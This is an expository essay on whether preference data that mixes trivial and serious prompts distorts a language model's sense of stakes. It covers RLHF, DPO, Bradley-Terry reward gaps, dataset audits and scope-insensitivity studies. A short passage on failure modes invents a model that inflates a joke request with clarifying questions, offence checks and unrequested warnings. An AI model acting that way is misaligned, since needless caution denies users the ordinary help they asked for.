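# Does mixing trivial and serious choices in preference data distort a language model's sense of stakes?

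## Preference data, reward models and the meaning of stakes

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a language model judged better. Developers use them in post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The prompts range from idle amusement to medical emergencies. If a comparison about a joke and one about a possible heart attack enter training in the same form, will the trained model distinguish between their stakes?

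Three invented prompts make the question concrete.

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer | Entry in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants a joke about a pirate | A short pun about getting lost at C | The same pun, then a paragraph explaining it | One win |
| A user pastes in a CV and wants a cover letter for a bookkeeping job | A letter that draws on the CV | A stock letter that would suit any job | One win |
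| A user has had a tight chest and an aching left arm for an hour and wonders whether to lie down | Advice to call an ambulance at once | Advice to rest and see how things are in the morning | One win |

In each row, an annotator reads both answers and picks one, and the dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Only the wording of these texts indicates that the pirate joke is a matter of taste and the chest pain possibly a matter of life and death. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) objects that repairing a safety flaw and polishing a phrase are each recorded as a single "win". Such feedback is ordinal, which means it gives only the order of two answers. Cardinal feedback would also give the size of the difference. Whether leaving out the size does any harm depends on how training uses the wins.

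### From a comparison to a tuned model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and detailed account of how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected preference data. A crowdworker typed a message asking for help with any text-based task, saw two answers, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, with another comparison at the next turn and about four in a typical conversation. For a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful answer, which then counted as the worse one.

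The workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where workers marked the weakest preference and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". They left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition. When the researchers judged a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

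Lambert shows other ways to collect a preference in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, including side-by-side tests inside ChatGPT, thumbs up or down, and graded scales that run from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Most of this variety is lost before training because, according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the rankings to a chosen and a rejected answer.

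The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it puts out one number for a whole answer instead of a guess at the next word. Annotators never supplied such numbers, so the developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

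$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y_w)\, -\, r(x,\,y_l)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers, and $r$ is the score. The chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the reward gap, which is the score of $y_w$ minus the score of $y_l$. A logistic curve turns this gap into a probability, so a gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 4 about 98%.

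For each pair, the reward model's scores imply a probability that the annotator would make the choice they actually made, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.69 when the two responses score the same and falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total penalty over all pairs. The plain version of the method applies the same formula, with the same coefficient, to the pirate pair and the chest-pain pair.

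Only the gap between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to both chest-pain answers would leave every predicted choice unchanged, so under this assumption it means nothing to say that the good ambulance answer scored higher than the good pirate joke. The gap does predict how often people will choose the higher-scoring answer, and Bai and colleagues checked those predictions against actual choices. Their reward models for helpfulness predicted the share of choices very well across the range of gaps. Models fitted to helpful and harmless data together were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the gap implied. This calibration concerns how often people choose an answer, and it leaves open whether a bigger gap goes with a bigger difference in outcomes.

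With a reward model in hand, developers tune the language model itself. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Whitfill and Slocum write its goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

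where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In words: take the average score of the model's answers to each prompt, add these averages up over all the prompts, and look for the model with the highest total. A penalty or a limit keeps the result close to the model that training started from.

The sum combines scores from different prompts, although annotators only ever compared two answers to the same prompt. A point gained on the pirate joke therefore makes up for a point lost on the chest pain question. When the model cannot improve on both, the sizes of the reward gaps determine how much it gives up on one to gain on the other. Much of the dispute about stakes is over whether anything in the preference data makes those sizes sensible.

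Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised, does without the separate reward model. It starts from the observation that a tuned model already contains a score of sorts. Take the probability that the model now gives to an answer, divide it by the probability that the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gave to it, take the logarithm and multiply by a constant $\beta$. An answer that has become more probable since tuning began has a positive score, and one that has become less probable has a negative score. DPO puts these implied scores into the same Bradley–Terry penalty:

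$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from before. Training lowers this penalty directly, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given gap. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.1$, at which a gap of 1 requires the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one to grow about 22,000-fold. In an answer of several hundred words, a slight change in the probability of each word is enough to produce that growth, because the probabilities multiply. Under DPO, each of the three prompts still contributes one pair and one term to the sum.

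### What the datasets contain

Anthropic's widely reused preference data contain about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from attempts to provoke harm. Chehbouni and colleagues audited the data and found conversations about cooking, history and holidays in the helpful part. The other part covers subjects including theft, drugs, violence and racist language, and its seriousness varies widely. Given the same instructions, some workers asked about violent crimes while others asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The data have no severity labels, and Chehbouni and colleagues criticise giving every sample equal weight, however grave the harm.

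The helpful and harmless parts do not separate trivial prompts from serious ones. A request for advice about chest pain is a request for help, so it belongs in the helpful part, alongside requests for recipes. An answer can also win in the harmless part without being good. In a hand-checked sample of about 4,200 preferred answers, roughly 44% were themselves harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse. Another 44% or so were failures to understand or respond, and just 12% were sensible refusals or explanations.

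On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, members of the public enter a prompt and vote on answers from two models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes after the site's first months in *Chatbot Arena*. The site mainly ranks models, but researchers also use the votes as preference data for training. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those cases, although there was often very little difference between the answers. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

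For each vote, LMArena (2025) releases the conversation, the outcome (a win for one of the two models, a tie, or both bad) and tags for categories such as mathematics, creative writing and hard prompts. None of the key fields it lists records how much the answer mattered to the person who asked.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are more orderly, with recruited annotators and written guidelines. *HelpSteer* (2023) began with 10,459 prompts for tasks such as brainstorming, rewriting and summarising. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added 7,118 comparisons in which annotators said whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest release, with 40,476 comparisons: 46% general, 22% code, 20% in languages other than English and 12% science and mathematics. All four categories describe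 the kind of task. The developers also filtered out potentially unsafe material, including harmful and illegal content. This removes some serious prompts, though a plain question about chest pain would presumably pass the filter.

Developers often combine several such collections. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) trained on a mixture of open datasets, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one such mixture of nearly 800,000 pairs. UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the responses, supplies 340,025 of them. PKU-SafeRLHF, the only component built around safety, supplies 26,874, or a little over 3%.

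Besides differing in numbers, the sources in a merged dataset disagree about what makes a good answer. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identified which features of an answer were associated with winning in seven datasets. Reddit users favored informality and jokes, while Anthropic's annotators disfavored them. Anthropic's annotators also preferred a model to deflect unethical requests, while on LMArena a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A model that learned the wrong manner for a serious request may therefore have learned it from contradictory labels rather than from the equal weight of trivial and serious pairs.

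None of these descriptions reports what share of the prompts is serious, and the figures they do give are poor substitutes. The 3% from the safety dataset leaves out every medical, legal and financial question elsewhere in the mixture, and it includes whatever trivial prompts the safety dataset has. Jung and colleagues do have categories for health, clinical analysis and legal matters, but a topic label is weak evidence of how serious any one prompt is. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT from four countries and, judging the answers on their own, classed about one in five as high-risk. The rate was 33–48% for questions about symptoms or the care of a condition, and 8–12% for general health information. These ratings mix the danger of the question with the quality of the answer, and the conversations are ordinary use, not preference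 data. Still, counting every "health" prompt as serious would lump together very different questions.

### What stakes are

The stakes of a decision are how much better or worse things go depending on which option someone takes. Let $V(x,y)$ be how well things go if the user gets answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The stakes in choosing between answers $y$ and $y'$ are then $|V(x,y) - V(x,y')|$. When the outcome is uncertain, $V$ is an average over what might happen. The tight chest may well be a strained muscle, but a modest chance of a heart attack makes the choice between the ambulance and a night's rest high-stakes.

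This expression has the same form as a reward gap, so the two are easy to confuse. The reward gap comes from choices and tracks how reliably judges pick one answer, while $V$ concerns what happens afterwards.

It also follows that the stakes of a comparison depend on how the answers differ. Suppose both answers to the chest-pain message say to call an ambulance at once, and one has neater formatting. The subject is still grave, but the choice between them hardly matters. Such pairs are probably common. Jung and colleagues found that both models were correct in 67% of cases where a mathematical question had a definite answer. Voters still named a winner in 56% of those cases, so their votes recorded something other than correctness, most likely style. Mixed-stakes data, meaning preference data with both trivial and serious prompts, will therefore contain many low-stakes comparisons under serious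 prompts.

Stakes are easy to confuse with several other properties that often accompany them, most obviously the seriousness of the topic. When a novelist asks for help with a chapter about a massacre, the subject is grim, but the worst likely result of a poor answer is a dull page. Someone who asks whether to add bleach to the vinegar in a bathroom cleaner seems to be asking about housework, but a wrong answer can expose them to chlorine gas.

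Preference strength is how much better someone judges one answer to be than another. Whitfill and Slocum measured it by asking annotators what they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. One of their high values, 6.34 on their scale, was for a question about common data structures in computing, where the rejected answer consisted of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". People strongly preferred the other answer, but the bad one was unlikely to harm anyone. Conversely, two replies about chest pain may differ in a single line, with one telling the user to call an ambulance and the other to drive to hospital alone. A hurried annotator could easily mark the first as only "slightly better".

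Even a rating scale with more steps may not capture stakes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) gives its top helpfulness score, 4, to an answer "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", so a perfect pirate joke and perfect advice about a heart attack both score 4.

Agreement among annotators is separate from both the stakes of a choice and the strength of a preference. Nearly everyone would reject a joke with its punchline missing, while two experienced cardiologists may disagree about whether a patient needs surgery. Five people can also be unanimous that one answer is only slightly better.

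Difficulty is also a poor measure of stakes. A number theory puzzle may defeat most people, but little harm comes from getting it wrong. It is easy to answer whether a small child can take an adult's dose of a painkiller, yet a wrong answer could seriously harm the child. LMArena's "hard prompts" tag, which covers about a third of recent prompts, marks demanding questions, so it doesn't show which prompts are important.

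Attitude to risk is how much someone minds a gamble compared with a certain result that is equally good on average. If two people with the same savings and needs consider putting everything into one company's shares, one may buy while the other refuses. They have the same amount to lose, so their difference in caution doesn't prove that either has misjudged the stakes. Similarly, a language model's hedged answer can come from a general aversion to risk, without any grasp of what is at stake.

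A solemn tone is the easiest of these to produce and probably the most misleading. A mock funeral speech for a goldfish is solemn, while an emergency dispatcher may sound brisk and almost flat. If a model used a pirate's voice to tell the user with chest pain to call an ambulance, the tone would be grotesque but the advice would still be right.

### Recognising, valuing, acting and speaking

A language model's sense of stakes has four parts, and a model may have some without the others. It recognises stakes when it can tell from a prompt that much depends on the answer. It values them when it gives the difference between a right and a wrong answer the weight it deserves relative to other differences, such as tone or length. It acts on them when, for example, it asks a question before guessing, checks a dose, puts more effort into the answer, or gets a person's approval before deleting a file.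 It expresses them when its urgency and register suit the situation.

A model may correctly classify the chest-pain message as an emergency when asked, yet reply to it with a friendly list of relaxation exercises. It recognizes the stakes but fails to act on them. Another model may attach a sober warning to every medical question, including trivial ones, so its warnings don't show which questions are serious. Preference training acts most directly on what a model says and does, because annotators compare answers. The ability to recognize stakes may come mostly from earlier training on text, which covers both serious subjects such as heart attacks and light ones such as pirates.

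Sensitivity to stakes is the degree to which a model's judgements and actions change, in the right direction and by an appropriate amount, when only the stakes change. It can go wrong in four ways. To illustrate, suppose the worse answer does 1 unit of harm for the pirate joke, 100 for the cover letter and 10,000 for the chest pain.

- **Everything treated alike.** The model behaves as though all three were worth about 100, with the same care and the same length of answer for each.
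- **Trivial matters inflated.** The joke counts for 5,000. The model asks clarifying questions about it, checks it for possible offence and adds a note on the real harms of piracy.
- **Serious matters played down.** The chest pain counts for 50. The user gets some thoughts on posture, with a suggestion to see a doctor if the ache persists.
- **Serious matters in the wrong order.** The model distinguishes large from small but puts them in the wrong places, for instance by taking more care over the cover letter than over the chest pain.

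Several of these can look the same from outside. A model that overrates the joke and a model that underrates the chest pain will both show too small a difference between the two, and only an outside standard for each prompt can tell these cases apart. The causes may also differ. If equal wins do damage, they would most likely make the model treat everything as equally serious. Ranking the stakes in the wrong order needs some further cause, such as a habit of judging stakes by grave vocabulary, which would put the novelist's massacre ahead of the bleach and vinegar.

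## How people respond to magnitude and what annotators record

People supply many of the judgements in preference data, so a weakness in how they judge size could affect training. One such weakness is scope insensitivity, in which the value people place on something barely changes when there is many times more of it. Economists and psychologists have argued about it since the 1980s.

### The classic experiments

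After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to base their claim for damages on contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon hired economists to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) used a questionnaire to ask 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl die. Each person saw only one of three versions, in which the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

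The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The mean was only a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds. Answers varied so widely within each group that the study could have missed a modest effect, and Desvousges and colleagues calculated that samples at least twice as large might have made the difference statistically significant. The difference would still have been small, at about $71 for the most birds and $59 for the fewest in their main model. Exxon had an obvious interest in the survey failing, although Desvousges later recalled expecting it to pass.

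Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, reported a related effect called embedding, in which the value of a thing depends on whether people price it alone or as part of something larger. Three groups answered a short telephone survey. Each group put a price on one good, and the first two then said how much of their total should go to narrower goods within it. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reprints the mean amounts:

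| Good | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Respondents valued rescue equipment at $123 on its own but at $14 as a share of environmental services. The mean for rescue equipment alone was also nearly as high as the mean for either of the broader goods, though the medians differed more, at $25 for rescue equipment and $50 for each of the others. Carson adds that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, and that economists expect people to pay less for a good once they have paid for others.

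In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) kept the number of lives saved constant and varied the number at risk. They asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees, where it would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. The students rated the benefit on a scale from 0 to 8, giving 6.5 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.5 for camps of 250,000. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

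The students marked down large camps just as much when aid already met most of the need as when the camp had hardly any clean water. This suggests that they weren't acting on fears of riots or reinfection in a crowded camp, which should have weighed most where water was scarcest. In an earlier study with 54 students, 44% said outright that it was better to save 4,500 lives in the smaller camp. Nearly all of them had just agreed that the two programmes would save the same number.

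Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing. It differs somewhat from the result with the birds, where shoppers ignored a number that arguably should have influenced them. Here the students responded to a number that arguably should have made no difference.

### Proposed explanations

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people often judge a whole set by their feeling about one typical member and neglect how many members there are. Someone reading about the ponds may picture a single exhausted duck in black oil, and that picture is the same in all three versions. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) at least shows that individual cases affect donations. In its experiment with videos about a humanitarian crisis, viewers gave most after photographs and stories of individuals, and least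 after a mixture of stories and statistics.

Another explanation is diminishing sensitivity. A second candle brightens a dark room noticeably, but a thirty-first makes little difference. Psychologists describe this with a power function,

$$\psi = k\,\phi^{\beta}$$

where $\phi$ is the actual magnitude, $\psi$ the magnitude a person perceives, $k$ a constant and $\beta$ usually a number below 1. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments on the death tolls of wars that gave a $\beta$ of 0.32, at which ten times the deaths seem only about twice as bad. When the experimenters presented the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, $\beta$ rose to 0.99, which is almost exact proportionality. The insensitivity therefore depends heavily on wording.

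People also attend to proportions. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. The three diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required the treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people, and their median requirements were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Only 28% gave the same number each time. Proportions may have affected the bird survey too, because it described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which are all small shares.

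Kahneman and Knetsch preferred a different explanation, that people who answer such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. If that fully explained the survey results, they would have little bearing on annotators, who aren't contributing to a cause. But Bishop (2018) points to embedding in private goods and real transactions, where moral satisfaction is an unlikely motive. Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, and the results mostly went against this explanation too.

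### The dispute over better surveys

Carson blames much of the apparent insensitivity on poor surveys, with small samples, vague descriptions, implausible programmes and settings that don't encourage people to pay attention. He lists more than 30 studies, on subjects such as wetlands, sea turtles and deaths in car accidents, in which separate groups valued a larger and a smaller version of something and the larger version drew significantly more money. He concedes that the bird survey probably does show insensitivity, but gives it little weight because it was a quick questionnaire in a shopping mall.

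This list refutes the claim that people always ignore scope, but it shows much less about whether they respond enough. Schkade and Payne had people think aloud while they answered the bird questionnaire. When Carson removes the two largest answers from their data, the means are $54, $62 and $88. They now rise with the number of birds, but a hundredfold increase in birds raises the value by only 64%. Carson tests whether the difference is greater than zero, and he says that economic theory doesn't fix its size. In 1993, a panel of experts advising the US government warned against "inadequate responsiveness" to scope. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) were still arguing with Desvousges and others about what would be adequate.

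Value also doesn't have to grow in proportion to number. At a constant price per bird, someone who offered $80 to save 2,000 birds would owe $8,000 for 200,000, which few people could spare. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species may have good reason to care little whether oil kills a tiny share of the population or 2% of it. Carson gives the example of Mono Lake in California, where people valued two successive rises in the water level highly and a third much less. Their answers were sensible, because the third rise would have toppled many of the rock towers the lake is famous for.

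This objection is weaker against the refugee studies, where the number of lives saved stayed the same. It is also weaker for questions about stakes, which depend on outcomes rather than budgets. If a wrong dose harms ten patients instead of one, the harm is about ten times as great, whatever anyone would pay to prevent it.

### Judging side by side or one at a time

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they see them together (joint evaluation) or each one alone (separate evaluation). In his best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People will pay more for the bigger dictionary when they see both, but more for the intact one when each person sees only one. This is because a torn cover is easy to judge alone,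 whereas hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

Numbers of lives may also be hard to judge in isolation. Students in Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' study first set their thresholds for the three diseases on separate pages, then ranked three treatments shown side by side. The treatments would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives, and the one that saved the most lives saved the smallest share of those at risk. Most students now ranked by the number saved, and only about 16% ranked purely by proportion. The second task also stated how many lives each treatment would save, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the options together.

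Joint evaluation also has a weakness, Kahneman argued, because people who see several quantities may give higher answers to larger ones merely to appear consistent. The Mono Lake answers are evidence against this, because people valued the largest change least.

### What this means for annotators

An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt. When advice to call an ambulance appears next to advice to rest, the better answer is easy to see, so scope insensitivity should seldom reverse a label. But stakes vary mostly between prompts, and annotators never compare the chest-pain pair with the pirate pair. If the label records only which answer is better, the annotator gives no estimate of magnitude for scope insensitivity to distort.

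When developers ask how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another, whether on a scale up to "much better" or as a willingness to pay, the annotator rates each pair without seeing the others. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people implicitly compare an object they see alone with others of its kind. A joke without its punchline is much worse than most jokes, and dangerous advice about chest pain is much worse than most medical advice, so an annotator could easily rate the alternative "much better" in both cases.

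Diminishing sensitivity would have a similar effect. With the exponent from the war studies, the harms assigned earlier to bad answers about the joke (1 unit), the cover letter (100) and the chest pain (10,000) would feel like 1, 4 and 19. That exponent comes from a very different task, so the figures only illustrate how far a range can shrink.

Annotators work through many prompts and may remember the chest pain prompt when they reach the joke, but remembering it may not help much. The students in the plane study rated eight scenarios in succession and still gave the large camps lower ratings, although the instructions told them to treat each scenario independently.

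But people can see that a heart attack matters more than a pun without grasping a large number. The classic experiments mostly varied a quantity within one kind of case. Their closest parallel in preference data would be two prompts about the same drug, one from a nurse who needs the dose for a single patient and one from a pharmacist writing a protocol for 10,000. An annotator who pictures one patient in both cases would give the response pairs for both prompts the same rating. Annotators seem more likely to overlook this difference in scale than the difference between medicine and jokes.

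These findings come from shoppers, students and telephone respondents, so applying them to annotators, who do a different job, is an inference. The annotation studies described earlier show only that labels are noisy, that people choose even when little depends on the choice, and that a preference can be strong when the stakes are low. To show scope insensitivity in annotators, a study would have to vary only the stakes and measure how much their ratings of preference strength change.

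Any scheme that asks annotators how much a difference matters needs such a check, because their answers may be insensitive to scope. Asking for dollar amounts instead of ratings may not fix this. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, had separate groups of museum visitors judge 37 public issues by what they would pay or on various rating scales. The dollar ranking of the issues correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the rankings from the other scales, which suggests that people relied on much the same feeling to answer all the questions. The size of a dollar answer also depends on how one asks. In a companion survey about oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues found that 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when asked about that specific sum, while only 3% named that much or more unprompted.

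Asking annotators about consequences may work better. In research on lawsuits that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people found a company's conduct equally outrageous whether the harm was mild or severe, but they took the harm into account when deciding how harshly to punish the company. Developers could ask annotators which of two bad answers to different prompts would do more harm. They could also raise the number of patients in a prompt from 100 to 10,000, leave both answers as they are, and see how much the rating changes. A rise of 64% would pass Carson's test, but it would reflect only a small part of a hundredfold increase in harm.

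## The argument that pairwise choices leave stakes out

The worry about mixed-stakes data comes down to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Preference data mix comparisons with very different stakes.
2. The label on each comparison records only which answer won.
3. Training gives the model no other information about stakes.
4. When the model gives up quality on one prompt to gain it on another, the exchange follows from what training gave it.
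5. So the trained model has a distorted sense of stakes.

Whitfill and Slocum come closest to defending this whole argument. They conclude that ordinary preference training makes trade-offs between prompts "arbitrarily", because it has no data on how to make them.

The datasets described earlier mix trivial and serious prompts, though many comparisons between answers to serious prompts may have low stakes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined answers on contested topics such as immigration and abortion in UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's data. The chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone and writing style, and seldom in the position they took.

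### What a list of winners leaves open

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find a developer's favourite model from ordinal comparisons, however many it receives. In their setup, the developer has preferences between whole language models, and the method picks one from the set that training could actually produce. Every method fails to pick the favourite for at least one combination of set and preferences.

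Suppose one model tells the better pirate joke, another gives the better advice about chest pain, and they are otherwise identical. Two developers, Anna and Ben, agree about which joke is better and which advice is better. Anna cares more about the advice and wants the second model, while Ben cares more about the joke and wants the first. Because they agree on every pair of answers, they produce identical datasets. A method that uses only the dataset must pick the same model for both of them, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Anna and Ben will agree on those too.

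Leaving stakes out could make a much worse model look better. In an example with three prompts, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, which is worth 100 units of utility. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A's advantage is worth 100 units and B's total only 0.4.

The theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible preference, including Ben's peculiar one. A method that used the prompts to weight medical advice above jokes would fail Ben, but it would suit Anna and almost any real developer. The proof also assumes that the only options are a model with the better joke and a model with the better advice. If training could produce a third model with both, Anna and Ben would both want it, and ordinal data would be enough to find it.

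### Agreement mistaken for importance

Reward models do put out sizes, so they may seem to recover what the labels omit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of people choose the winning answer, the reward gap is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is therefore large when people agree and small when they are split. Three invented cases show what follows.

| Difference between the two answers | People who choose the winner | Reward gap |
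|---|---|---|
| One has an obvious spelling error | 95 of 100 | 2.94 |
| One gives dangerous medical advice | 95 of 100 | 2.94 |
| They recommend different treatments in a grave medical dilemma | 60 of 100 | 0.41 |

The spelling error gets the same gap as the dangerous advice, as Whitfill and Slocum also point out. Its gap is seven times as large as the dilemma's, which reflects greater agreement rather than greater importance, since anyone can spot a misspelt word but thoughtful people disagree about a risky operation.

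A small gap can be correct. If well-informed people are split because both treatments are about equally good on average, little depends on the choice, even if the illness is serious. The gap is misleading when people are split for another reason, such as not knowing the fact that would settle the question.

A single Bradley–Terry model also misleads when users have different needs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that its scores are those of a "mythical" user, whose favourite answer may serve real users badly. In an invented example, 80 of 100 users prefer a breezy reply to a cautious one by 1 point each. The other 20 prefer the cautious reply by 10 points, because they would come to harm without its warning. The cautious reply is better by 1.2 points on average. But a user with a very strong preference can only choose the same answer every time, so the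 breezy reply still wins about 58% of the votes and scores 0.34 higher.

If one person made each comparison many times, and the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the scores would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, as Gölz and colleagues note. In preference data, however, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for the average model. With a single comparison, the winner's observed share of votes is 100%, whether the pair concerns a comma or a heart attack. Fitting that result alone would push the gap between the two answers' scores towards infinity.

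Reward models learn finite gaps by generalising from similar pairs, which recovers some preference strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports simulations in which small networks learned from 50 comparisons labelled only with the winner. The gaps they learned correlated with the true differences in utility, even when the simulated judge never made a mistake. The paper warns that this information can be weak and noisy, and that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing grounds a comparison between a poem and a program. The same would apply to pirate jokes and chest pain if the dataset never compared them with each other.

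Anyone who infers the strength of a preference from the noise in people's choices needs to know in advance how noise depends on strength. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular relationship, but Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) point out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that developers mostly cannot check it.

### Order within a prompt and trade-offs between prompts

For some purposes, the sizes of the differences in reward don't matter. To pick the best of several answers to one prompt, a reward model only has to rank them correctly. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that it is enough for the model to learn any order-preserving transformation of the true reward.

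Trading one prompt against another requires more, as four invented scores show.

| | Poor joke | Good joke | Poor advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score squared | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

Squaring the scores leaves all four answers in the same order. Suppose a model can improve either its joke or its advice, but not both. It gains 2 points from the joke and 1 from the advice under the original scores, so it should improve the joke. The squared scores make those gains 4 and 7, so it should improve the advice instead. Even a complete ranking of answers across both prompts therefore doesn't determine which improvement is worth more.

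Whitfill and Slocum also show that two sets of scores rank all models identically if and only if multiplying every score in one set by the same positive number, and then adding a constant for each prompt, gives the other set. The constants may differ between prompts because every model answers the same prompts, so the constants change every model's overall score by the same amount. Scores for different prompts therefore need a common unit but not a common zero.

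The lack of a common zero does cause problems when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep the best answers from a large pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had six reward models each select the top 30% of about 1,500 answers to 378 prompts. The selected answers had mean helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the selections worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

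The two largest losses were in models trained on pairwise choices. Although Bradley–Terry training leaves the constant added to each prompt's scores undetermined, these models had evidently learned something useful about differences between prompts. However, those differences concern helpfulness, which is separate from stakes.

Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the longer version of the paper by Sun and colleagues, finds no theoretical reason to avoid this. Under its assumptions, annotators would make fewer mistakes, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Such comparisons would help give the scores for different prompts a common zero. But judging the ambulance advice a better answer than the pirate joke doesn't show which would be worse to get wrong.

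### Putting a price on better answers

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as the common unit. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who stated what they would pay for the better answer in over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. The payments were hypothetical, and for part of the data the annotators rated each improvement against a reference improvement worth 1. Annotators reported taking roughly 6–10% longer to state an amount than to just choose. In a separate check, their judgements matched about 67% of the time.

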